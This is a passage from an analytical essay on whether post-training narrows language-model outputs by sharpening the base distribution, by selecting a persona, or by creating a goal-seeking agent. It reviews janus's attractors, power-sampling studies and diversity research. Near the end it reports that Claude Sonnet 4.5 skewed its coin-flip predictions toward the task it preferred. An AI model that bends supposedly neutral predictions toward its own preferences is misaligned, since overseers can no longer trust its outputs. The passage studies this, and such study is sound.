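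This weakens step 2 of the argument, because supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match examples, not to find the best answer. janus had inferred, partly from the attractors, that OpenAI had trained the model on outcomes, but the same attractors appeared in a model trained by imitation.

One reply is that someone had selected the examples by their quality. If a model gives answer y with probability p(y), and a rater approves it with probability a(y), the approved samples have the distribution

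p′(y) ∝ p(y) · a(y)

Suppose two answers are equally likely, and raters approve the first 60% of the time and the second 30%. A model that imitates the approved samples gives the first answer 67% of the time. After three rounds of sampling, rating and imitation, the share is 89%, and it approaches 100% with further rounds. Imitating approved answers can therefore have much the same effect as training on a reward.

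It is less certain whether this happened at OpenAI. Jan Leike of OpenAI told a researcher that the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. Some of those models may have been through RLHF, in which case text-davinci-002 could have learned their tendencies from the samples. Leike did not say how OpenAI had trained them, and the published descriptions don't settle the question.

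The correction also raises the question of why the training method should matter to agency. A critic of the idea that reinforcement learning creates agents pointed out that both methods produce a policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. We can't tell from that description whether the system computing the probabilities ranks outcomes. The correction therefore doesn't refute the chooser view, but it removes a reason for believing it, since the behaviour of text-davinci-002 is no longer evidence of what reward training does.

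### Attempts to reproduce the results

If reward training produced the behaviour, text-davinci-003 should have shown it at least as strongly. In a 2023 post, Conjecture compared OpenAI's models on random numbers and found that text-davinci-003 did not favour 97. Conjecture also argued that the KL penalty keeps the entropy of an RLHF model close to that of its starting model, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit. But the penalty only does this when it is strong, which it often isn't in practice.

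The best-known reply is that token entropy can look normal when every story has the same ending, so text-davinci-003 could still be narrow. The commenter who made it had found that model's poems much more alike than those of text-davinci-002, and much harder to change with instructions. *Generative AI mode collapse* also lists a refusal to write unrhymed poems among the effects of preference training. But this reply gives little support to the chooser view, because raters who find rhyme easier to judge than free verse could produce the same result.

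Rhyme does bear on goals in another way, because a model that reliably completes its rhymes probably has to prepare for the last word of a line before reaching it. One commenter on janus's post suspected that tuned models plan further ahead than base models. Another guessed instead that a base model already finds the same promising continuations but gives them only a little extra weight, because most text doesn't follow them, and that tuning makes it rely on them heavily. If so, the output would look more purposeful even though the model planned no more than before. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from the model's probabilities alone.

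Other results were less extreme than the post suggests. Two commenters tried the bare question "are bugs real?" on text-davinci-002. Its answers began with "Yes" 38% of the time and with "Bugs are real" another 12% of the time. Only about 36% opened in the way that usually led to the "no simple answer" template. When the prompt also asked for a clear and concise answer, more than 95% of the answers were direct. Such a small change to the prompt should not have had this effect on a system whose goal was to avoid the question, though it might have on one whose goal was to satisfy the user.

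Davinci also produced the greentext ending when the Conjecture researchers ran part of the same prompt through it at a temperature of 0.3. In six of the ten completions the narrator left within a few lines, and three others became repetitive. The ending was already among davinci's likely continuations, and a low temperature was enough to bring it out, as one would expect if tuning had only sharpened the model's output distribution.

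The fine-tuned model's preference for the number 97 is the hardest of janus's results to explain by sharpening, because neither base model favoured that number. It still isn't strong evidence for a chooser, because the model may have learned the preference from its fine-tuning examples, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often 97 appeared in them.

### Saying "probably" every time

Another criticism is that a good assistant should often give near-identical answers. As one commenter put it, if a user asks whether a claim is true and the model assigns it an 80% probability, the model should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in 80% of conversations and "no" in the rest.

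Suppose a model is 80% confident that the answer is "yes", its confidence is accurate, and it may only say "yes" or "no". If it always says "yes", it is right 80% of the time. If it says "yes" with a probability of 80%, it is right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Saying "probably" is better than either, because every user then learns how uncertain the answer is. A base model has to express its uncertainty in the spread of its samples, because its task is to predict what someone might write next. An assistant can put its uncertainty into words, so its answers can become nearly identical without losing that information.

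This explains much of the fixed behaviour without assuming the model has any goal beyond answering well, but it doesn't explain why the model keeps giving 97 as a random number. Someone who asks for a random number wants the answers to vary, so a model that always gives the same one has failed at the task. The same commenter attributed this to reward models scoring each answer separately. That explanation fits RLHF better than it fits text-davinci-002, although raters who judge samples one at a time for supervised fine-tuning can't select for variety either.

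A capable chooser would not always be predictable. In West and Potts's games of rock paper scissors, the best strategy was to play at random. If the chat models were trying to win, their narrow play is evidence that they played badly. A chooser with no preference between two options could also pick either one. A system without goals may still give the same answer every time, so narrow output does not by itself show that a system has goals.

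A defender of the chooser view could answer that the model's goal need not be the user's. Another commenter proposed that a base model in effect first samples a goal for the conversation and then writes text that serves it. Human feedback would then concentrate the probability on the few goals that raters like. This is close to persona selection, with goals in place of characters. It fits the cheerful stories and cautious answers well, but a reply pointed out that it is hard to think of a goal for which 97 is the best random number. And when janus had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python interpreter generating random numbers, its output was fairly even, and more even than davinci's. A model that valued 97 for its own sake should have favoured it there too.

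### Lookup tables and thermostats

A lookup table shows that outputs can be narrow without a chooser. Suppose it lists one answer for every prompt, with 97 next to the request for a random number. Its entropy is zero, no temperature can change its output, and its answers need not have been likely in any base model. Yet it has no goals, because it doesn't compare outcomes. Its designer may have searched for the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, but that search ended before anyone used the table. Reward training could likewise use an optimizer to select a model's answers without creating an optimizer inside the model.

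A lookup table can't easily recover from edits, because it needs a separate entry for every possible edit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token edits. A model that returns to its template after a remark it has never seen must be using some general rule, so janus's edits are stronger evidence than the repeated answers.

A thermostat has a general rule of this kind. It turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. After someone opens a window, it brings the room back to the same temperature, whatever the weather. It is as reliable as any attractor in janus's post. But it responds to one reading with one action and doesn't predict what will follow. If someone puts a candle under the sensor, the heating stays off and the room goes cold.

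Ordinary text prediction may be enough to explain why a model returns to its usual kind of answer after being pushed away from it. One commenter on janus's post inserted "you are a murderer" into a wedding toast, and the model's continuation soon became wholesome again. The commenter argued that any predictor that is confident about the kind of text it is writing will treat such an insertion as an oddity and go back to what is likely. If fine-tuning had made evasive answers the most likely kind, the model would return to them for the same reason.

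The section break in the wedding story looks more like a change of method, which the thermostat can't make. janus predicted that such breaks would become more common when the story offered no short, plausible route to a wedding. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate this. Even if the prediction held, the result would be ambiguous. For example, a romance written by a base model might have a 1 in 100 chance of moving smoothly to a wedding and a war story a 1 in 10,000 chance, while each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a section break followed by a wedding. Among the stories that reach a wedding, the break would then appear in about 2% of the romances and 67% of the war stories. Reweighting the base model's stories towards weddings would therefore produce the pattern janus predicted, without any change in how the model plans.

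If a chooser would repeat its answer in 95% of cases like these and a system without goals would do so in 80%, a repeated answer multiplies the odds in favour of a chooser by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Someone who thought a chooser was 20% likely would move to about 23%. These numbers are invented, but any pair this close gives a small update, and both sharpening and persona selection also predict repeated answers. An observation would be much stronger evidence if only a chooser were likely to produce it. One candidate is a stable ranking of outcomes, which would lead the model to the same result even if the wording, the order of the options or the action needed to obtain it changed. Tests of preference look for this stability.

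## Whether a sharpened base model behaves like a chat model

If post-training only sharpens a base model's distribution, sharpening a base model without demonstrations or human ratings should produce chat-like behaviour. Some of that behaviour should be missing if post-training selects a persona or creates a chooser. Several groups have run versions of this experiment, mostly to find out whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning skills.

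### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole answers

Whole-answer sharpening, unlike a lower temperature, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α:

π(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

The sum runs over all possible answers y′, and researchers call π the power distribution. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use two-token answers to show that it can favour a different answer from the one a low temperature favours. In their example, the first token *a* always leads to *b*, while the first token *b* leads to *a* or *b* with equal probability. The table rescales their probabilities to sum to one and uses an exponent of 4, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.25:

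| Answer | Base model | Temperature 0.25 | Whole answers, power 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ab* | 44.4% | 29.1% | 76.6% |
| *ba* | 27.8% | 35.5% | 11.7% |
| *bb* | 27.8% | 35.5% | 11.7% |

The more likely first token is *b*, at 55.6%, and a low temperature raises that probability further. But two answers start with *b* and share the 55.6%, and the most likely single answer is *ab*. Lowering the temperature changes *ab* from the most likely answer to the least likely. A low temperature therefore doesn't always sharpen the distribution over answers in the strict sense, which requires their order to stay the same.

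Tomihari and Sato show that if one opening has a single possible ending and another has n equally likely endings, whole-answer sharpening gives the first opening n^(α−1) times the odds it has at the matching temperature. Here n is 2 and α is 4, so the factor is 8. With a thousand endings it would be a billion. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), proves that the two methods can give almost entirely different answers even when every answer is two tokens long.

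### Power sampling compared with reinforcement learning

Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly for real text, because the sum has a term for every possible answer. Karan and Du approximated it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution when its total is unknown. Their program writes a draft, picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. The new version x′ replaces the old version x with probability

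min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)])

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ as a rewrite of x. The unknown sum cancels, and more probable drafts tend to survive. After enough rewrites, the drafts follow the power distribution. Karan and Du used an exponent of 4 and ten rewrites for each block of 192 tokens, which took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

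They compared the results with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which they used to train the same models on competition maths problems. The scores for the base model Qwen2.5-7B, with one answer per prompt, were:

| Task | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
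| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Everyday requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 7.1% | 5.3% | 8.6% | 7.6% |

On MATH500, power sampling produced 86% of GRPO's improvement, although sampling at an ordinary low temperature produced 54%. The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model for mathematics. Karan and Du report their largest advantage over GRPO, 59.8 points on HumanEval, for a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. That comparison is much less informative, because Phi is a chat model and GRPO training lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

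AlpacaEval is the only one of these tasks without right answers. GPT-4-turbo judges a model's answers to 805 everyday prompts against its own answers, and the score is the model's win rate, adjusted for length. Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate by only 1.5 points. Phi, a smaller model, had a win rate of 14.8% without any sharpening. This is not a controlled comparison, since the two models come from different developers, but it suggests that a sharpened base model is not yet a good assistant.

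Power sampling also narrowed the answers less than GRPO did. Karan and Du measured how probable each MATH500 answer was under Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO's answers clustered at the highest probabilities, while power sampling's were more spread out. With several attempts per problem, power sampling solved more problems than GRPO.

However, this spread may come from the sampler. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that existing samplers don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. At high exponents, the Metropolis–Hastings program accepts almost only more probable rewrites and then gets stuck. Separate runs can get stuck in different places, which would make the answers look more varied than true samples from the power distribution.

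Another sampler writes 64 drafts in parallel and regularly replaces low-weight drafts with copies of the others. In one run that Talwar and colleagues traced, the final drafts had only six different beginnings. They then tried a simpler rule that keeps the four most probable of 16 drafts after every 64 tokens and copies them. With the Qwen2.5-7B base model, this rule scored 70.0% on MATH500, and the sampler scored 70.6%. These methods seem to work by selecting probable text, whether or not the results follow the power distribution. The gains show that a base model's more probable solutions are often its better ones, but they show little about how a fully sharpened base model would behave.

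### Training a model towards the sharpened distribution

Researchers can avoid the sampling problem by training a model towards the power distribution. Reinforcement learning with a suitable KL penalty does this if the reward is the log-probability of an answer under the starting model. The same method can therefore either sharpen a model or reward it for correct answers.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared the two on maths problems. One reward was the answer's log-probability, which, without a KL penalty, favours the single most probable answer. The other depended on whether the final answer was correct. All three starting models were chat models, so the study tests the effect of further training and not the step from base model to chat model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt:

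| Model and test | Start | Power sampling | Sharpening reward, best checkpoint | Sharpening reward, end | Correctness reward, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 38.2 | 46.3 | 40.9 | 1.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 58.3 | 65.8 | 63.5 | 19.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 35.4 | 12.0 | 40.9 |

Training for correct answers was stable, and its advantage was largest on the difficult AIME competition problems, while sharpening was competitive on easier ones. Beam search, which extends several candidates at once to find one highly probable answer, reached 69.2% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-3B and beat both kinds of training.

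The power sampling scores may be too low. With an exponent of 1, the power distribution is the starting model's distribution, so the sampler should score the same as ordinary sampling. But for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500, it scored 47.7%, while ordinary sampling scored 58.3%.

The sharpening reward led to collapse because long answers are usually less probable than short ones, since each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than one. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token answer has a probability of 35% and a 200-token answer has one of about 7 in 10 billion. Training towards probable answers therefore shortens them until they are too short to contain the reasoning. Training towards the power distribution with an exponent of 4, instead of the single most probable answer, ended almost as badly, with MATH500 scores of 9.2% for Llama and 19.8% for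 Qwen2.5-3B. When Mittal and colleagues scored answers over a fixed number of tokens, which removed the advantage of stopping early, the final scores under the sharpening reward were 44.5% for Llama and 60.0% for Qwen2.5-3B.

Talwar and colleagues also trained models towards the power distribution with an exponent of 4, including one true base model, Qwen2.5-7B. The base model collapsed into very short answers, and they report no score for it. Its chat version did not collapse, and that version's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 78.4% on MATH500 and from 35.9% to 41.0% on GPQA, the best results of any method they tried on that model. Phi gained less than two points over low-temperature sampling on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA. Talwar and colleagues conclude that sharpening works only if a model already tends to write answers of a reasonable length, and that chat training can give it this tendency.

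Strong whole-answer sharpening favours short answers, but chat models often write longer answers than their base models, as Llama 2 did in the comparison by Lake and colleagues. This is a serious problem for the view that a chat model is simply a sharpened base model. Something other than sharpening, such as long demonstrations or raters who like detail, must produce the extra length. A reward based on average probability per token would remove the bias towards short answers, but its optimum would not be a power of the base distribution. Sharpening may still explain why answers are so alike once other training has made them long.

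*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a student model trained to match, in a single answer, what power sampling achieves by generating and scoring 16 candidates. On MATH500, the student achieved 94% of the sampler's gain. The same training also improved a model already trained with GRPO. If GRPO had worked only by sharpening that model, it must have stopped before reaching the full benefit of sharpening.

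### Many attempts at one problem

Researchers often measure useful variety by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@256 of 99%. A model that always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the others scores 70% at every k.

According to Tomihari and Sato, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that training with verifiable rewards often helps when a model has few attempts, but that the base model can do better when both have many. One would expect this if training concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already find. But Tomihari and Sato also cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained for long enough could outperform their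 base models even with many attempts. In Mittal and colleagues' study, training for correct answers raised Qwen3-4B's pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 45.6% to 66.7%.

A higher pass@k does not rule out sharpening. If a correct solution has a probability of 1% and 990 different wrong ones have 0.1% each, sharpening with an exponent of 1.5 raises the correct solution to 3.1%, because it starts out ten times as likely as any single wrong one. Talwar and colleagues saw a similar effect in the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, where an exponent of 1.5 improved pass@k at large k and higher exponents reduced it. Pass@k measures whether a model can still produce correct solutions within k attempts, so it cannot show what made the model favour its most frequent answers.

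Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, ran a better test of how narrowing works. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, and the Qwen2.5-7B base model on two sets of maths problems, one of 7,500 and a harder one of 3,840. During training, they counted how many problems each model had solved and how many different final answers it had given. For comparison, they sampled the same number of answers from the untrained models. The models in training solved problems faster at first but eventually fell behind the untrained ones.

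The models also gave fewer different answers to problems they had never solved. GRPO compares the reward for each answer with the average reward in a group of answers to the same problem. If every answer is wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Only the KL penalty then directly affects the model's answers to that problem, and it pulls the model back towards its starting distribution, so the loss of variety must have spread from the problems the model did solve. Song and colleagues call this the transfer of diversity degradation. They reduced the loss of variety with a bonus for answers the model had rarely given and a penalty for repeating an answer within a batch.

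The formula for the KL optimum can't explain this spread, because it treats each prompt separately. The result therefore supports the idea, central to persona selection, that training on one prompt changes the answers to others. But the network could have learned something other than a character, such as making all its next-token predictions more peaked or using one method of solution everywhere. Counting different answers doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If the network's predictions had only become more peaked, the starting model's most common wrong answers should usually still be the most common.

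### From maths problems to opinions

Almost all of these tests use problems with right answers, so they are only indirect evidence about opinions and tastes. In maths, sharpening helps when correct solutions are more probable than individual mistakes. There is no such link between probability and correctness when a model is asked which of two tasks it prefers. The comparisons with GRPO also cover only one stage of post-training and leave out the demonstrations and ratings that teach a model to speak as the Assistant.

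Even in maths, the most probable text can lead to the wrong answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, combined power sampling with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote among several sampled answers. Power sampling sometimes put more probability on correct reasoning overall but lowered the accuracy of the vote by up to 18.5 percentage points. Suppose correct reasoning has a probability of 60% on one problem and 55% on another. If sharpening changes these to 100% and 45%, the average rises from 57.5% to 72.5%, but a large vote now gets the second problem wrong.

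The same thing can happen with opinions, because whole-answer sharpening acts on each wording separately. Suppose a base model answers a disputed question "yes" 70% of the time, in 100 equally likely wordings, and "no" 30% of the time, always in the same words. Each "yes" wording then has a probability of 0.7%. Sharpening with an exponent of 2 raises "no" to about 95%, which reverses the majority opinion even though every complete answer keeps its rank.

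A chat model whose usual opinion differs from its base model's could therefore still be a sharpened base model. A fair test should ask for one-word answers, so that each opinion has only one wording. With free-form answers, researchers would need the probability of each wording as well as the total probability of each opinion.

### Attractors in Llama 2

Sharpening may also explain attractors like those janus found by editing text-davinci-002's answers. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) looked for such attractors in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, comparing its base and chat versions in three experiments at a temperature of 1.

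In the first, each model invented 100 customers, one at a time, and wrote each customer's review of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The chat model's customers were much more alike:

| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | under 10 to nearly 70 | 28 to 35, most often 32 |
| Gender | about 80% male | almost all female |
| Nationalities | many | American, Chinese and a few Mexican |
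| Myers-Briggs personality types | all 16 | 6 |
| Average length of review | 109 characters | 457 characters |
| Sentiment of reviews (−1 to +1) | −0.75 to +0.97 | almost all near +1 |

The chat model often chose the first names Emily and Samantha, and its reviews repeated phrases such as "game-changer". A clustering algorithm sorted the sentences of its reviews into 6 groups and those of the base model's reviews into 14.

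The gender result is hard to explain by sharpening, because the base model mostly invented men. Sharpening gender alone would have produced even more men. But gender was one detail in a longer profile, and sharpening whole profiles can make a minority trait dominant if the most probable profiles include it. The models may also have received the request in different formats, since chat models expect a special template. Persona selection does not easily explain the result either, because a helpful assistant has no clear reason to invent only women. The glowing reviews are easier to attribute to a cheerful character.

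In the second experiment, each model wrote 200 continuations of "Grace Hopper was", each up to 128 tokens long. Mohammadi converted the continuations to embeddings and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. The base model's were scattered, while the chat model's formed four groups, including one of biographical sketches and one of lists of interesting facts. Maps of this kind can exaggerate the gaps between groups. The average similarity between two continuations was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model. The similarity measure compares the texts' words and gives rare words more weight, so it reflects wording at least as much as meaning.

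The third experiment measured token entropy in 100 continuations of a sentence about Steve, the CEO of a startup. Mohammadi used only the five most likely tokens at each step and found an average of 1.48 bits in the base model and 0.96 bits in the chat model, equivalent to a choice among about 2.8 and 1.9 equally likely tokens. Mohammadi concludes that a model with such low token entropy can't produce answers with varied meanings. This doesn't follow, because token entropy can be low even when the texts end differently.

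The evidence for attractors comes from a follow-up to the Grace Hopper experiment. Mohammadi took one of the chat model's usual descriptions, changed "She was" to "She was not" and let the model continue. The first few tokens had low probabilities, but the text soon returned to a familiar description and the probabilities rose again. Mohammadi reports that the base model had no such attractors, even at low temperatures, and compares the chat model to a goal-directed agent that seems to have decided in advance what to say.

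This is weak evidence, because Mohammadi gives only one example of a model returning to its usual answers after an edit, does not count how often this happens, and gives no data for the base model at low temperatures. Researchers have since confirmed the general loss of variety in newer models, including Olmo 3, but a narrower range of answers doesn't imply that a model returns to them after an edit.

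Even if the comparison with the base model is correct, it doesn't rule out sharpening. Suppose that after an edit the base model has ten equally likely next words. One leads back to a stock description that always continues in the same way, and each of the other nine leads to 100 equally likely continuations. The chance of returning to the stock description is then:

| Method | Chance of return |
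|---|---|
| Base model | 10% |
| Base model at any lower temperature | 10% |
| Whole answers, power 2 | 91.7% |
| Whole answers, power 4 | 99.999% |

Lowering the temperature has no effect because the ten next words are equally likely. Sharpening over whole answers strongly favours the stock description because it is 100 times as probable as any other complete continuation. A sharpened base model could therefore have an attractor that never appears when the base model is sampled at low temperature. Yang and colleagues found that a few words from a chat model made a base model's later text more predictable, which shows that real base models have openings that lead into predictable text.

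A direct test would insert the same edits into a base model's text, generate many continuations of similar length and keep the most probable ones. If these continuations returned to the chat model's stock description about as often as the chat model does, sharpening would be enough to explain the attractor. Sharpening would not explain it if the chat model kept returning to a text less probable under the base model than other complete continuations.

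## Whether one character or many lie behind the narrow answers

A model that answers a question "red" half the time and "green" half the time may be writing as many characters, half of whom always say "red" and half "green", or as one character who can't decide. The entropy of its answers is one bit in both cases, so a test of persona selection has to measure the differences between characters separately from each character's own indecision.

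### Variation within and between people

Psychologists can separate differences between people from variation in one person's answers by asking each person the same question twice. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, applied this method to language models, treating each model as a population of simulated people.

In their colour task, 150 simulated people each named the colour they most associated with a word, and did so twice for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". The variation within a person, ΔE_within, is the perceived difference between that person's two colours. The variation between people, ΔE_between, is the average difference between colours from different people. The diversity score for a word is

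d = (1/S) Σ |ΔE_within − ΔE_between| / √2

where the sum runs over the S people. If everyone has the same tendencies, one person's two answers should differ about as much as answers from two people. If people have settled but different associations, the answers from two people should differ more. Human participants, who picked from 88 colour chips, showed this second pattern and had an average score of 15.82.

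The formula separates the two cases less well than this reasoning suggests, because it takes the gap between ΔE_within and ΔE_between for each person before averaging. Suppose red and green are 60 units apart. In a large population where half the people always say "red" and half always say "green", ΔE_within is 0 and ΔE_between is 30, so the score is 30/√2, or 21.2. If everyone instead picks red or green at random each time, ΔE_between is still 30, but each person's two answers are either 0 or 60 units apart. The gap is therefore 30 for everyone, and the score is again 21.2. Averaging ΔE_within over people first would give 30 and a score of zero.

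If Murthy and colleagues computed the score as written, a high value doesn't prove that a population contains distinct individuals. A low value is more informative, because individuals with settled answers who disagreed with each other would always produce a high one.

In the second task, simulated people answered questions about ten animals and ten American politicians, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A clustering model that doesn't fix the number of groups in advance estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each word. In human data the average probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Random disagreement should not raise this probability much, because it doesn't sort people into groups who answer many questions alike.

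### The five pairs of models

Murthy and colleagues compared five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. Within each pair, the second model had further training on human or AI preferences. They dropped models that gave too many invalid answers, which removed one pair from both tasks and another from the colour task.

| Less trained model | Preference-tuned model | Colour task: effect on diversity | Similarity task: effect on diversity |
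|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat | Starling | similar or lower | generally lower |
| Mistral-Instruct | Zephyr-Mistral | similar or lower | generally lower |
| Gemma-Instruct | Zephyr-Gemma | exception when temperature varied | exception |
| Tulu 2 | Tulu 2 DPO | no valid comparison | generally lower |
| Llama 2 base | Llama 2 Chat | no valid comparison | no valid comparison |

No model reached the human score of 15.82 in the colour task. In the similarity task, a few of the less trained models reached the human level, but most models had a very low probability of more than one concept. The estimated effect of preference training was −0.495 on the colour score and −0.079 on the probability of more than one concept. The effect on the colour score is small if it is on the same scale as the human score.

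The similarity task also gives the clearest evidence about who was answering, and its results look more like one undecided individual than a population with different views. Two people picked at random agree on about half of these judgments. Two simulated people agreed about as often or less, but their disagreements rarely divided them into groups with shared views. People's judgments also vary more about politicians than about animals, and the models did not reproduce this difference.

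The study is limited as evidence about chat models in general. The only pair with a true base model, which was also the only pair trained with human feedback, dropped out of both tasks. The remaining results compare models that already followed instructions with models that had additional training on AI preferences, not base models with their chat versions. In the colour task, for the reason given above, the fall could come from less variation between simulated people or from less random variation within them.

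### Predicting what individual people do

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a much larger dataset of human behaviour, made up of transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They measured the probability a model gave to each person's actual response, rather than simulating a population. They compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with versions trained to follow instructions, to reason or to process images.

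In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models. These gaps are small but have grown. Among Qwen's instruction-following models, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

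A model that has only become more predictable would also do worse on this measure, because people's responses are noisy. Binz and colleagues therefore checked accuracy, which depends only on the model's most likely response. If post-training had left that response unchanged, accuracy should have stayed the same or risen. Accuracy fell, so they conclude that greater predictability can't be the only cause.

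This counts against strict sharpening as a complete explanation, since sharpening doesn't change which answer is most likely. The result is easier to interpret than a comparison of essays would be. In one of the experiments, participants pressed E if a word existed and R if it didn't, so each response had only one possible wording.

The loss of human-likeness doesn't establish that one character has replaced many. The loss was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. A careful assistant would make fewer of the mistakes people typically make when they reason, but training that rewards correct answers would also remove those mistakes from a model with no stable character. The loss was also not inevitable. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on earlier human data of the same kind, predicted people's behavior better than its starting model did on experiments outside its training data, with an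 effect size of 0.28.

### Asking for another character

If post-training only makes the Assistant the default, a prompt that asks for someone else should bring back other characters' answers. Murthy and colleagues tested this with personas that specified a race, gender, home town, age and occupation. For comparison, they used unrelated sentences from Wikipedia and the same sentences with their words shuffled. Both increased diversity more than the personas did. Raising the temperature had less effect than changing the prompt in the colour task, and both had tiny effects in the similarity task. A shuffled sentence doesn't describe anyone, so much of the extra variety was probably noise.

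Binz and colleagues ran a more direct test. Before each transcript they placed an interview with facts about the participant, including age, education, nationality and clinical diagnoses where available. The interviews had almost no effect on prediction, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02. They didn't help even in studies of child development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

The interviews didn't help base models either, and base models are supposed to contain many characters, so the interviews' failure to help post-trained models doesn't show that post-training erased the other characters. A few facts may not be enough to describe a person. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, point out that people with the same demographic profile differ enormously. They recommend giving a model samples of the person's own dialogue,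 or a long life story, instead.

Like Shanahan and colleagues, Kang and colleagues treat a base model as a mixture of speakers. They think post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the conversation. They compared matched base and chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on five collections of dialogue. The chat models received an instruction to continue as the user, while the base models received only the dialogue. The base models predicted human text about as well as their own, while the chat models predicted their own text very well and human text much less well.

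Chat models therefore imitate users poorly when given a short instruction to do so, but this test can't distinguish persona selection from sharpening. Suppose people say "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, and a base model has learned these frequencies exactly. Its average loss is 0.88 bits on both human answers and its own. If training sharpens the split to 95% and 5%, the loss falls to 0.29 bits on the model's own answers and rises to 1.35 bits on human answers. This is the pattern Kang and colleagues found, although training has not selected a persona in this example.

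Prompts can still greatly change what chat models write. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors on 12 topics. One version of the prompt told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Within each model, this raised the effective number of directions of variation in the answers' embeddings from 17.4 to 28.9. The share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%.

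The poet prompt also told the models to avoid clichés, so the gain may not have come from a new character. A prompt that gave no persona but asked the models to avoid the metaphor most language models would produce reduced the share of answers that used the most common idea by about the same amount. Neither prompt significantly increased the number of distinct ideas, which rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, while the share of answers that could not be classified rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%.

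Role-play provides better evidence that other characters remain available. To build their Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues had chat models play hundreds of roles, and a judge accepted many of the performances. So a chat model can still write as a bard or a ghost. These studies don't establish whether a group of such characters would disagree the way a group of people does.

### Completions outside the chat format

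Another way to look for other characters is to leave out the markers that divide a chat into turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the bare text "Please write me a poem about cats". The model continued with a closing quotation mark and the metadata of a Jupyter notebook, including the programming language's version number, rather than a poem. Jupyter notebooks are files that combine code and text, and the model had apparently treated the request as text stored inside one.

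A base model might do this, since requests for poems appear in code. The model can also stop writing as the Assistant within a chat. When a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 continued a Python script that calls Anthropic's software. Marks and colleagues also cite Nasr and colleagues, who found that asking a chat model to repeat one word many times could eventually make it produce text resembling its pretraining data.

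These cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training has turned the whole network into one character. They fit a narrower version of persona selection, in which the chat format makes the Assistant very likely and other contexts don't. But notebook metadata has no speaker, so this completion shows only that the model can still predict other kinds of document, not that it can still write as other people. A single completion also can't show how varied the model's outputs are. A better test would sample many continuations of the same bare text from the base and chat versions of a model and compare how much they vary.

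Some of the Assistant's traits do appear outside its turns. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted coin flips that led to different tasks, it favoured the outcome leading to the task it preferred. In one example from Marks and colleagues, heads led to a probability question and tails to a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 combinations of liked and disliked tasks, its base model usually stayed near 50%.

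The same model always changed the subject when given a document to continue that was titled as instructions for making anthrax. If the Assistant's traits leak into other speakers' text in this way, the model can still write other characters, but not as the base model would write them. The coin flips also show how post-training could narrow answers in a setting its examples hardly cover, since almost all of those examples train the Assistant's turns.

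### What would count as one persona

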